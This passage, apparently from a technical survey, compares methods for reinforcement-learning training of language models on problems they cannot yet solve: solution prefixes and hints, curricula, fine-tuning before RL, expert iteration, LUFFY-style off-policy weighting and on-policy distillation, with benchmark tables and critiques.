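The curriculum needs a rule for withdrawing the help. AdaBack, one existing method, keeps a range of prefix lengths for each problem. A success lowers the upper end of the range, and a failure raises the lower end. Zhu and Han found that this settles at a level where the model succeeds with some help, and that only about 40% of training prompts ever came without any. Their alternative, Monotone Frontier Curriculum (MFC), ignores failures:

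1. Each problem has a maximum number of steps to show, which starts at the full solution.
2. At each visit, the method shows a random number of steps between zero and the maximum.
3. The model writes eight rollouts and trains on them with GRPO.
4. If at least half succeed, the maximum falls to the number of steps just shown. It never rises.

For a problem with a four-step solution, the chance that the prompt includes no solution steps starts at one in five. It rises to one in three after the model succeeds with two steps shown, and to 100% after it succeeds with none. By the end of training, about 60% of prompts included no solution steps.

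Zhu and Han trained on 128 of the unsolved problems and compared the results with ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems in their set, using the same compute. The last column covers 22 new problems that Qwen3-1.7B had also failed 64 times.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B, nine benchmarks | Qwen3-0.6B, nine benchmarks | Qwen3-1.7B, 22 unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 22.9% | 0.6% |
| GRPO, 2,000 problems | 44.3% | 31.3% | 23.9% |
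| Equal mixture of five prefix lengths | 45.2% | 30.6% | 25.6% |
| AdaBack | 45.8% | 32.8% | 29.5% |
| MFC | 47.3% | 34.0% | 31.8% |

The curricula also improved coverage. On 90 AIME problems, pass@256 for the larger model was 57.8% before training, 60.0% after GRPO and 70.0% after MFC. The curricula used a stronger model's solutions and GRPO did not, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the extra information. The evidence that MFC beats AdaBack is weaker, because they differ by only four correct answers out of 176 on the 22 unsolved problems.

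### PrefixRL

Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, get the solutions from the model itself. Their method, PrefixRL, works as follows:

1. The starting model attempts each problem until it produces one correct solution. At a pass rate of p, this takes 1/p rollouts on average.
2. The method cuts three prefixes from each solution, at random points between 40% and 80% of its length.
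3. The model trains on the 3,000 prefixed problems together with the 1,000 originals, and the update skips the prefix tokens.

The objective is the sum of the two kinds of pass rate:

Σ p(x) over the original problems + Σ p(x, z) over the prefixed ones,

where p(x, z) is the pass rate when the model continues from prefix z. Adding the second sum could in principle favour a policy that is worse on the originals. Setlur and colleagues prove that it doesn't, in the sense that every policy that maximises the whole objective also maximises the first sum. They assume that all the stored solutions are correct and that some policy the model can represent reproduces them with certainty. That policy has a pass rate of 1 on every original and every prefixed problem, so the two sums can reach their maximum together, and a policy that falls short on either cannot be optimal.

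The theorem compares only the best policies. It doesn't show that training will find one, and a small model that can't represent a perfect policy might still improve on prefixed problems while getting worse on the original ones.

A second theorem bounds how far the trained policy can be from the best one after T updates:

gap ≤ O( √(KL(μ ‖ π₀) / T) + √(log(T · |F| / δ) / N) ).

Here π₀ is the starting model, μ is the policy behind the stored solutions, and KL measures how much the two differ. N is the number of rollouts used to fit the value function in each update, |F| is the number of value functions to choose from, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. If μ is the starting model restricted to its successes, the KL term is ln(1/p), where p is the pass rate. This is 6.9 at a pass rate of one in a thousand and 13.8 at one in a million, so harder problems need little extra training,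 although collecting the solutions still takes 1/p rollouts each. But the paper assumes that μ reproduces one particular solution with certainty. The KL term is then minus the log of that solution's probability under the starting model, which is far larger for a solution of thousands of tokens.

Setlur and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with output length for ordinary training but only polynomially for PrefixRL. The reason is the same as for a backward curriculum.

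The PrefixRL experiments used problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned for long reasoning, had failed to solve in 512 tries. The strongest baseline first fine-tuned the model on the same stored solutions and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached that baseline's training accuracy with half the compute, including the compute used to collect the solutions. Its final accuracy on the training problems, attempted without prefixes, was more than 45 points higher than the baseline's and over three times as high. With Qwen3-4B, the lead was 30 points. On AIME 2025, pass@1 for the Llama model rose from 38.2% to 61.3%, about 12 points above the fine-tuned baseline.

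Part of the saving comes from continuations being shorter than full solutions. Each training batch used less than half as many sampled tokens as in ordinary training.

### Transfer to problems without a prefix

Setlur and colleagues call it back-generalization when a model trained only on prefixed problems improves on the original ones. In one set of runs, they trained on a limited range of prefix lengths and then tested every length. Accuracy rose first near the trained range, then on shorter prefixes, and finally on the original problem. When they trained only on very long prefixes, accuracy on the original problem took longer to improve, but the improvement was still measurable after 800 steps.

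The model can move away from the approach in the prefix. On one hard problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first about 90% of the continuations did too. This share fell steadily during training, while mentions of Dirichlet's theorem, which started below 2%, became more common. The model's answers to the problem without a prefix shifted in the same way. Counting keywords is a crude way to detect a strategy, and this experiment covered only two problems, but the shift is hard to explain as imitation.

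In a further test, the researchers used a whole hard problem and its solution as the prefix, and trained the model to solve another problem that needed a similar strategy. Pass@4 reached 63% on the trained problem and 60% on the one in the prefix, which the model had never trained on. Ordinary training on the trained problem alone brought pass@4 on it to only 18% and helped little with the other. An unrelated problem in the prefix gave no such gain, so the gain seems to depend mainly on the prefix being relevant.

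### POPE and human-written solutions

POPE, developed by Qu and colleagues, uses solutions from people or another source. For each problem, it tries a few evenly spaced prefix lengths and keeps the shortest one with which the starting model succeeds at least once. If none works, it uses a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. The prompt includes instructions to study the partial solution, identify what it has established and continue from there. Training uses equal numbers of hard problems with and without this guidance.

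The table compares training with and without guidance in Qu and colleagues' experiments with hard and easy problems. Each cell gives Qwen3-4B-Instruct's pass@1 after each kind of training, with the unguided result first.

| Training problems | Hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% → 15.5% | 49.6% → 53.1% | 31.0% → 37.8% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% → 14.3% | 57.2% → 58.8% | 37.2% → 38.1% |
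| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2% → 14.0% | 61.9% → 62.0% | 37.0% → 40.5% |

Qu and colleagues report 58% on AIME 2025, against 48% for the base model. Most of that gain comes from the easy problems in the mixture, since the same mixture without guidance reached 57.2%. Guidance helped much more on the hard problems, where it prevented most of the drop in performance that the easy problems otherwise caused. Without any easy problems in the mixture, it raised pass@16 on the hard set from 32.9% to 42.5%. Guidance also helped more on HMMT, a harder contest than AIME.

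The method depends on the model's ability to follow instructions, because the model has to build on text it would almost never write itself. Qu and colleagues explain in two stages how the learning transfers to attempts without guidance. With guidance, the model learns to finish from a promising intermediate point. Because reasoning models also go back over earlier steps, some guided rollouts pass through points near the start of the problem that the model can reach without help. Without guidance, the model then only has to reach one of those points.

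They tested this explanation by instead telling the model to use the partial solution without repeating, paraphrasing or referring to it. Performance with guidance improved, but pass@32 without guidance fell, and the model's unguided solutions no longer resembled the guided ones. A developer who wants transfer to unguided problems should therefore let the model restate the given steps, even though this makes the guided problem slightly harder.

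Setlur and colleagues doubt that joining learned endings to the model's own openings explains everything. In their single-problem runs, the model's early steps on the original problem changed even though it had never trained on them, and more than 90% of the prefixes in one run did not contain the strategy in question. They attribute this to parameters that the guided and unguided cases share, though both mechanisms could operate at once.

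### QuestA's partial solutions

*QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a problem together with part of a written solution as a hint. The hint comes from DeepSeek-R1's final solution and leaves out the long reasoning that came before it. Training begins with the first half of the solution and later uses only the first quarter.

In theory, a good hint divides the search in two. If the model has a one in a million chance of solving a problem, and a hint covers half of the difficulty, the model may have a one in a thousand chance of finishing from there. The number of samples needed then falls to about its square root, from roughly a million to a thousand. This requires a hint that the model had a reasonable probability of writing itself.

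QuestA raised the average accuracy of Nemotron-1.5B on five mathematics benchmarks from 53.1% to 63.3%, with no hints at test time. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 49.5% to 62.3%. Reducing the hints during training helped, since providing half of the solution for all 2,000 steps gave an average of 60.3%. A final stage without hints brought no further gain.

These gains are relative to the starting model, so they include whatever ordinary reinforcement learning would have achieved. *Teach to Learn* (2026) compares QuestA directly with ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO), but on a much weaker model. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 4.5% on nine benchmarks before training, 5.4% after GRPO and 6.1% after QuestA.

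### Hints that the model writes itself

A hint can also describe an idea or a plan without giving any of the solution's text. NuRL, the method introduced in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025), needs only the final answer to create such hints. Given a question and its answer, the model first explains why the answer is correct, then turns the explanation into a general hint about the knowledge the problem requires.

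Training uses ordinary GRPO until the model stops improving. After that, whenever all eight rollouts on a problem fail, the model makes eight new attempts, seven with a hint and one without. Including an attempt without a hint lowers the risk that all eight succeed, which would also leave no learning signal.

Compared with GRPO, NuRL raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 1.6 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.8 for OctoThinker-3B and 0.8 for Qwen3-4B. The GRPO runs used 16 rollouts per problem, at least as many as NuRL, so extra sampling doesn't explain the difference. When a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote the hints, the gains were 3.4, 3.0 and 1.4 points.

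Chen and colleagues also report that NuRL raised the Llama model's pass@1024 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 63.6% to 69.7%, while GRPO left it unchanged. They interpret this as a higher limit on what the model can solve. But each GPQA question has four answer choices, so a model guessing at random would get almost every question right at least once in 1,024 tries. The rise may only mean that the model's answers became more varied.

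*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAGE, in which the current model writes new hints from a reference solution throughout training. The hints have three levels of detail. The model first tries each problem without a hint, and SAGE moves up a level only if every rollout fails. Across six mathematics benchmarks, SAGE beat GRPO by 2.0 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3 for Qwen3-4B. For the Llama model, the share of training problems that never produced a success fell from 40.2% to 30.0%, and the model used fewer hints as training went on.

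SAGE took 2.3 times as long to train as GRPO, and GRPO did not train for the extra time in the comparison. A faster version, which chooses the level from the previous epoch's results, took 1.2 times as long as GRPO and gained 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2 points, so part of SAGE's advantage may come from the additional rollouts.

Liao and colleagues also tested whether the update should keep the hint in the prompt when it computes the probability of a rollout written with that hint. The rollout is on-policy only if the hint is kept. Removing it lowered average accuracy from 59.2% to 56.5%, even though the model gets no hints at test time. The model would rarely have written those rollouts without the hint, so the update behaves like training on another model's data.

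### When help does harm

The main risk is that the model learns to use the prefix or hint instead of learning to solve the problem. These methods are all evaluated without such help, so their benchmark gains reflect some transfer. During training, however, the reward can keep rising while unassisted performance stays the same.

Chen and colleagues compared four kinds of help that reveal increasing amounts of the answer: a general hint, the first quarter of a solution, an explanation of why the answer is right, and the answer itself. The more the help revealed, the lower the model's accuracy on new problems. When the prompt contained the answer, the model learned to repeat it without reasoning, despite instructions not to accept it blindly. For the AIME problem, "try to factor the left side" would therefore be a better hint than the two factors, and either would be better than the answer,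 117.

Help that the model doesn't need can also do harm. The table shows how Llama-3.2-3B performed when Chen and colleagues changed the timing of the hints.

| When the model gets hints | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Never (GRPO) | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| On every problem, from the start | 53.4% | 24.8% |
| On every problem, after GRPO stops improving | 53.1% | 26.6% |
| After all-fail groups, from the start | 56.1% | 27.6% |
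| After all-fail groups, once GRPO stops improving | 58.0% | 28.3% |

Only the last schedule did better than training without hints. Restricting hints to problems that the model had just failed made the larger difference.

*Teach to Learn* examines why hints can become harmful later in training. Groups with hints keep producing large advantages because the method creates these groups only for problems where ordinary groups produce no advantages. On Qwen3-8B, the gradients from solving with and without hints were often nearly perpendicular, so an update that improved performance in one setting did little for the other. With more hints per failed problem, unassisted accuracy rose faster at first but later declined, while in a run with one hint per problem it continued to improve.

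### Training a hint writer

Xia and colleagues train a second model to write hints that are likely to transfer. Their method, HiLL, shows this model the problem, a reference solution and one of the failed rollouts, so that the hint can address the actual mistake. It writes several hints, and the solver tries each one with a new group of rollouts. A hint that gives away the answer or a key calculation gets a negative reward. For other hints the reward is

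(chance of a mixed group) · exp(−ρ / T),

where T is a constant and ρ is the hint reliance, set to zero if it is negative. Hint reliance measures how much more probable the successful rollouts are with the hint than without it:

ρ = average of [log π(y | x, h) − log π(y | x)] over successful rollouts y,

where h is the hint. Xia and colleagues prove that the pass rate without the hint is at least p_h · exp(−ρ), where p_h is the pass rate with it. If p_h is 0.5 and ρ is 2, the model must already solve at least 6.8% of attempts without help.

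The bound describes the current model and doesn't predict what training on the hint will achieve. On a hard problem, reliance is high by definition. If a hint raises the pass rate from 0.001 to 0.5, ρ is at least ln(500), or 6.2, however good the hint is. The rest of ρ measures how much the hint changes the model's successful solutions, so ρ can help to choose between two hints that work equally well. In practice, HiLL divides reliance by rollout length, and the bound doesn't cover that version.

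### Annealing the hints

HATCH, the method in *Teach to Learn*, uses one model both to write hints and to solve problems, and gradually reduces the influence of rollouts with hints. Let s be the number of all-fail groups divided by the number of all-fail and mixed groups together, averaged over recent batches. HATCH multiplies the advantages of the hinted rollouts by

β = κ · s^γ, limited to at most 1,

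where κ and γ are settings. With both set to 1, a batch with 60% all-fail and 20% mixed groups gives hinted rollouts a weight of 0.75. When the proportions reverse, the weight drops to 0.25. The update for writing hints can also conflict with the update for solving problems, and in that case HATCH removes the conflicting part of the former.

HATCH's average score on nine mathematics benchmarks was higher than the best competing method's by 1.0 point on Llama-3.2-1B, 2.8 on Qwen3-1.7B and 4.3 on Qwen3-8B. On the Llama model, the competing method HiLL averaged 5.7%, only slightly more than GRPO's 5.4%.

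### Sources, timing and gains

The gains in this table come from different models, benchmarks and budgets, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The gains for QuestA, HiLL and HATCH come from the comparison on Llama-3.2-1B.

| Method | Help | Source of the help | When the model gets it | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFC | Opening steps | Stronger model | Less often as it succeeds | 2.7 to 3.0 points over GRPO |
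| PrefixRL | 40% to 80% of a solution | Starting model | On three quarters of prompts | About 12 points over fine-tuning then reinforcement learning (AIME 2025) |
| POPE | Short opening | People or another source | On half of the hard prompts | 0.1 to 3.5 points over the same mixture without guidance (AIME 2025) |
| QuestA | Half, then a quarter of a solution | Stronger model | On every prompt | 0.7 points over GRPO |
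| NuRL | General hint | Starting model | After all-fail groups | 0.8 to 1.8 points over GRPO |
| SAGE | Plan | Current model | After all-fail groups | 1.2 to 2.0 points over GRPO |
| HiLL | Hint about a mistake | Second model in training | After all-fail groups | 0.4 points over GRPO |
| HATCH | Hint | Current model | After all-fail groups, with falling weight | 1.7 points over GRPO |

Studies have reached different results on who should write the hints. Chen and colleagues found that NuRL worked better with a stronger model's hints than with the model's own. Liao and colleagues found the opposite with SAGE, which also scored 1.3 to 2.4 points higher than an existing method that used hints from GPT-5.2. The timing of the hints may explain the difference. NuRL's hints are all written before training, while SAGE's change with the model. When Liao and colleagues wrote ten hints per problem in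 advance, accuracy was still 2.0 points lower than with new hints. A stronger model that writes new hints in response to the learner's current mistakes might work better than either approach, but neither study tested this.

They also differ on how much training without help is necessary. MFC aims to increase it as far as possible, whereas QuestA gained nothing from a final stage without hints, and Setlur and colleagues saw transfer when every training prompt had a prefix. The amount needed probably depends on how much the help reveals and how similar it is to the model's own reasoning.

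### The need for a known solution or answer

Each method needs something that the verifier alone doesn't supply. NuRL needs the correct answer, and the model's explanation of that answer may be a rationalisation with faulty reasoning. Most of the others need a full solution from a person or a stronger model. PrefixRL can use solutions that the model finds itself, but only if the model sometimes succeeds, and there is no prefix for a problem that nobody has solved.

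Qu and colleagues expect guidance from even a correct solution to fail on problems that require knowledge the model lacks, because the model can't build on steps it doesn't understand. For those problems, they suggest the model may have to learn directly from the solution's text.

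## Training on demonstrated solutions

A developer can train a model on the text of a correct solution even if the model has never solved the problem. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the loss

−Σ log π(y*_t | x, y*_<t), summed over the tokens t of a supplied solution y*.

Fine-tuning on a demonstrated solution y* follows the gradient of log π(y* | x), which, unlike the gradient of the pass rate, has no factor of p. Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distill Where You Fail* that, in reinforcement learning terms, every token of the solution gets an advantage of 1. If a demonstration for the AIME problem starts with the factorisation, fine-tuning makes the model more likely to factor, even if it has never reached 117.

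### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Developers of reasoning models commonly fine-tune on demonstrations and then switch to reinforcement learning. Several papers from 2025 reported better results from mixing the two stages. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this advantage to two bugs in the software behind the fine-tuning baselines. Training programs often split a batch into smaller parts and add up their gradients. The more damaging bug let only the first part's gradient reach the optimizer. Fixing both bugs raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score after fine-tuning from 48.3% to 54.0%.

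They then fine-tuned on about 46,000 problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and ran GRPO for 500 steps. The table compares the results with LUFFY, a mixed method explained below, and with the best mixed method for each model.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six mathematics benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 52.2% | 33.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 57.0% | 43.7% |
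| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3% | 14.4% |
| Best mixed method, as published | 53.2% | 21.5% |

The difference is largest for Llama, which started with less mathematical knowledge. After fine-tuning, it began reinforcement learning with a training reward of about 60%, while the two mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues reran started near zero and never exceeded 30%. On Qwen, fine-tuning followed by 50 steps of GRPO reached 55.6% with about 55% of LUFFY's compute.

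This is the strongest evidence that imitation can raise a model's reward above zero using few resources. Limozin and colleagues ran each mixed method only once, but the gaps are much larger than the variation between their own runs. They did not test whether a mixed method helps after proper fine-tuning. On science and general-knowledge questions, the best mixed method still scored higher, at 62.5% against 59.9%.

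### Retraining on the model's own successes

The model can also supply the demonstrations. In STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model writes reasoning for each problem, keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, fine-tunes on them and repeats the process. When the model fails a problem, STaR gives it the answer and asks for reasoning that leads there. The model then trains on this reasoning as if it had not been given the answer.

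STaR resembles expert iteration, which Anthony and colleagues proposed in 2017. In expert iteration, a search procedure (the expert) improves on a network's decisions, and the network (the apprentice) learns to make those better decisions directly (*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, 2026). AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero combined expert iteration with self-play. For language models, the search is often just repeated sampling with a verifier.

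Expert iteration that relies only on sampling has the same difficulty as reinforcement learning. If the model trains on every success among N rollouts, the expected gradient is N · p · μ, which is the policy gradient without a baseline. Keeping one success per problem gives hard problems the same weight as easy ones, but the model still has to sample that success.

Current versions try to find more successes on hard tasks. *EvoCUA* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, shifts rollouts from tasks the agent solves easily to those where its success is uncertain. The theorem prover in *Compile to Compress* (2026) revises a failed proof until it compiles or the budget runs out, and is then trained on the successful revisions. *One to More, More to One* (2026) trains software agents by alternating reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on successes from the previous phase, concentrating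 on tasks the agents have not mastered.

Two recent results differ on how far this extends to unsolved tasks. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of simulated tasks in scientific discovery, expert iteration raised a 9-billion-parameter agent's success rate to 14.8%, while two comparison models reached 10.3% and 9.0%. Part of the gain came from fewer invalid endings, and the agent hardly improved on families of tasks in which it had never succeeded. *HexIt* (2026) trains a model to divide three-dimensional solids into blocks. Training on solved solids helped with some unsolved ones, as the number of solids with no success in 60 samples, out of 193 large test solids, fell from 133 to an average of 103.5 over two runs.

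### Adding a solution to a failed group

A developer can add a correct solution to a group only when all of the model's own attempts fail. With seven failures and one added solution, GRPO gives each failure an advantage of −0.38 and the solution +2.65, the same as if the model had found the solution itself. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) adds one expert trajectory to groups in this way. When only a handful of expert trajectories were available, this worked better than fine-tuning on them. *MAG* adds up to two stored expert runs to six of the web agent's own.

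*EmoGavel* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets the advantages directly. It trains a model to choose which of two descriptions better fits a person's emotions in a video. If all four attempts choose wrongly, it adds the right choice with an advantage of +u and gives each failure −u, where u is 1 minus the model's probability of the right choice. At a probability of 0.1, these are +0.9 and −0.9. In tests with deliberately altered descriptions, this raised the F1 score from 81.5% to 82.1%, or from 85.6% to 88.2% when another change to the reward was already in place. The inserted text is only a label, so the result is weak evidence about inserting long solutions. Inserting those could hurt accuracy on new problems. In the replay experiment on optimisation problems, the model learned its hard training problems while validation accuracy fell.

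### Importance weights

An inserted solution is off-policy because the student (the model in training) did not write it. The standard correction multiplies the solution's gradient by an importance weight, which is the solution's probability under the student divided by its probability under the teacher that wrote it.

Suppose a teacher's solution contains ten tokens that had a probability of 0.5 under the teacher but only 0.005 under the student, while the two models agree on all the others. Each of the ten tokens contributes a factor of 0.01, so the weight is 10^−20 and the solution has practically no effect. If the probabilities are swapped, the weight is 10^20 and this one solution dominates the batch. The weighted gradient is correct on average, but it estimates p · μ, so even a perfect correction brings back the vanishing gradient that the demonstration was supposed to fix.

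*MAG* does not have the teacher's token probabilities, so it divides by the student's earlier probability instead. The ratio starts at 1, but GRPO's clip limits how far it can rise. With ε = 0.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.001 to only about 0.0012 in one update, and would need about 35 such updates to reach 0.5. Setlur and colleagues found that off-policy training on stored solutions could make the reward collapse, which they attribute to highly variable or clipped weights.

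### LUFFY

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, which trains on one teacher solution and seven of the student's own rollouts per problem. It treats the teacher's probability of each token as 1, so the weight on each teacher token is the student's own probability, π. With an advantage of 1, the update raises the token's logit in proportion to π(1 − π), which is tiny when π is low. In the paper's experiments, training mainly reinforced tokens the model already favoured, its entropy collapsed and its early lead over ordinary reinforcement learning disappeared.

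LUFFY therefore replaces π with π / (π + 0.1), which multiplies the push by 0.1 / (π + 0.1)².

| Student's probability of the token | Push in fine-tuning | Push with weight π | Push in LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.009 |

The new weight makes the push on very unlikely tokens about ten times as strong, but still a hundred times weaker than in fine-tuning. This may explain why LUFFY learned so slowly on Llama in Limozin and colleagues' runs, since a model with little mathematical training would assign low probability to many of the teacher's tokens.

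Yan and colleagues report that LUFFY averages 50.1% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 45.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On a hard set of problems, Llama-3.1-8B's reward fell to zero under ordinary training but rose steadily under LUFFY. Those comparisons remain valid, but the reported lead over fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning (48.2%) is not, because the optimizer bug affected that baseline.

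### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation works like SDPO's self-distillation, except that the teacher is a separate, usually stronger model and needs no feedback. The advantage of token y_t in the student's own attempt is

A_t = log π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t).

Suppose the student starts the AIME problem by solving for x 95% of the time and by factoring 5% of the time, while the teacher would solve for x 30% of the time and factor 70% of the time. Solving for x then gets an advantage of −1.15, and factoring gets +2.64. As in SDPO, this signal is available even when every rollout in a group fails. But only tokens that the student writes get an advantage, so factoring gets none in the 66% of groups of eight where no rollout tries it.

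The average advantage over the student's choices is always zero or negative, because it equals the negative of the KL divergence between student and teacher. Han and colleagues found more negative advantages on all-fail prompts than on prompts that the student always solved, throughout training. The teacher also scores each token given what the student has already written, which may be wrong. Subtracting a baseline would leave the expected update unchanged, so a negative average is not a flaw in itself. The practical problem is that nearly all the sampled tokens are penalized and few show what to write instead.

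Their method, RSTG, leaves ordinary GRPO in place for other groups and makes three changes for all-fail groups:

1. It multiplies the distillation advantages by the teacher's success rate on the problem.
2. It keeps only tokens where the student is uncertain or disagrees strongly with the teacher.
3. It also fine-tunes the student on a correct solution from the teacher, which gives every token of that solution a positive advantage.

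With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, they added these changes one at a time. The averages cover four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.6% |
| GRPO with distillation on all-fail groups | 51.4% |
| With weighting by the teacher's success rate | 52.7% |
| With selected tokens as well | 53.2% |
| With teacher solutions as well | 55.4% |

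The teacher solutions brought the largest gain, which fits the explanation that distillation alone lacked positive examples. The other changes also mattered, since combining teacher solutions with plain distillation on all-fail groups gave only 51.7%, less than the 52.5% of a method that adds solutions to GRPO without distillation.

### Eleven methods on the same sparse problems

Fu's *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* compares imitation with other remedies for sparse rewards. Each method trained Qwen2-VL-2B for 500 steps on the same 20,830 hard visual maths problems. At the start, every attempt failed in 85% to 97% of GRPO's groups. The hints were the openings of reference solutions, and the distillation teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. The two test sets were 800 held-out problems from the same pool and 477 problems from DynaMath, a program-generated benchmark.

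| Training | Held-out hard problems | DynaMath |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 4% | 25.8% |
| GRPO | 41.0% | 27.5% |
| Hints | 51.4% | 31.2% |
| Hints, with imitation of the hint text (weight 0.001) | 52.0% | 30.8% |
| Hints, with imitation of the hint text (weight 0.002) | 52.4% | 32.9% |
| Distillation only | 40.5% | 29.1% |
| Distillation only, starting from teacher openings | 38.8% | 28.1% |
| GRPO with constant distillation on failed rollouts | 40.8% | 29.1% |
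| GRPO with distillation on all rollouts, fading to zero | 49.6% | 30.6% |
| Hints and fading distillation | 49.4% | 30.8% |
| PPO, value function trained by regression | 39.2% | 27.0% |
| PPO, value function trained by classification | 53.6% | 31.9% |

Plain GRPO still learned a great deal because each step used 256 problems, so about eight groups provided a signal even when 97% failed. Hints, fading distillation and the better value function each added roughly 9 to 13 points on the held-out problems. Combining hints with distillation added nothing more, probably because both solve the same early problem.

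Imitating the hint text made no measurable difference, though the imitation was given a tiny weight. Fu attributes the weak results of pure distillation to the teacher, which solved only 27.9% of the problem pool. But the distilled student scored 40.5% on held-out problems from the same pool, so unless the two measurements differ in some other way, the teacher's score was not a strict ceiling for the student. The teacher's default answers were very short, so its score may understate its ability.

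Distillation on failures alone did not help Fu's model, but Han and colleagues improved on GRPO with a version of it. Their version weakened the distillation over time, gave more weight to problems the teacher could solve, and used a stronger teacher. Any of these could explain the difference. Fu used one training seed per method and warns against ranking methods less than about five points apart. None of the eleven methods Fu compared included fine-tuning on complete solutions before reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not test the approach that did best for Limozin and colleagues.

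### Whether imitation narrows exploration

Fine-tuning can raise a model's pass rate while reducing the variety of solutions it explores. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems for between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs, then trained each version with GRPO. More fine-tuning raised pass@1 before GRPO from 15.1% to 18.7% but lowered the best pass@10 during GRPO from 80.6% to 48.1%, so choosing the starting model by pass@1 would have selected the one with the worst pass@10 during GRPO.

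Those pass@10 scores come from only 40 problems. An evaluation with 128 samples per problem gave a much smaller difference after GRPO, 59.7% versus 55.3%. All five versions also scored lower on this evaluation after GRPO than before it, so excessive fine-tuning cannot be the only cause of the drop.

The larger DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B showed no such reversal, which Aphale and Liu attribute to its higher pass rate of 35% to 41%. At a pass rate of 8.3%, half of all groups of eight contain no passing solution. The most heavily fine-tuned Qwen model fell below that rate during GRPO, while DeepSeek stayed far above it.

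Other findings are consistent with this. *SignalReasoner* (2026) reports noticeably worse results when reinforcement learning starts from the final fine-tuning checkpoint instead of an earlier one. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) finds that fine-tuned models have lower pass@k than their base models at large k. In *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a method that kept entropy higher during fine-tuning led to larger gains from reinforcement learning afterwards.

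Stopping fine-tuning early can also be a mistake. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compares four checkpoints from one fine-tuning run. After reinforcement learning, the earliest checkpoint generalised poorly, and those from about 2,000 steps onwards did much better, although their scores before reinforcement learning were only moderately higher. In that case the model apparently needed to learn the component skills thoroughly before reinforcement learning could combine them.

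Data quantity and variety may explain much of the disagreement. Limozin and colleagues had 46,000 demonstrations, and entropy stayed roughly constant during their reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues had one solution for each of 1,000 problems. Fine-tuning on these raised pass@1, but entropy collapsed and pass@64 fell after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which is partly why PrefixRL did better. Setlur and colleagues expect that avoiding the collapse would take a much larger dataset. Running reinforcement learning briefly from each of several checkpoints is a safer way to choose a starting point than relying on pass@1 after fine-tuning.

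### Who writes the solutions

Human solutions can contain ideas that the model lacks, but they are usually much terser than a reasoning model's own work. Qu and colleagues found that after several epochs of fine-tuning on human solutions, the model had memorised them and hardly explored, while after fewer epochs it could not write reliably in either its own style or the human one. Long reasoning traces written by people might work better, but they are prohibitively expensive.

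Such traces are easy to generate with a stronger reasoning model, and Limozin and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 this way. The teacher must be able to solve the problems, though. Han and colleagues found that distilling on only the 3.6% of problems that the student always failed and the teacher always solved worked better than distilling on the full set.

The model's own solutions are closest to what it would normally write, so training on them changes its other behavior the least. They also add the least new information, and the model has no solutions to the hardest problems.

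When a teacher provides several correct solutions, the student may learn most easily from the one closest to its own writing. *TREK* (2026) measures this closeness with a reachability score, which is the student's average negative log-probability per token after dropping the most and least likely tokens. Dropping them keeps boilerplate or a few rare words from dominating the score. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids imitation by putting the teacher's responses only in the prompt and training the student on its own responses.
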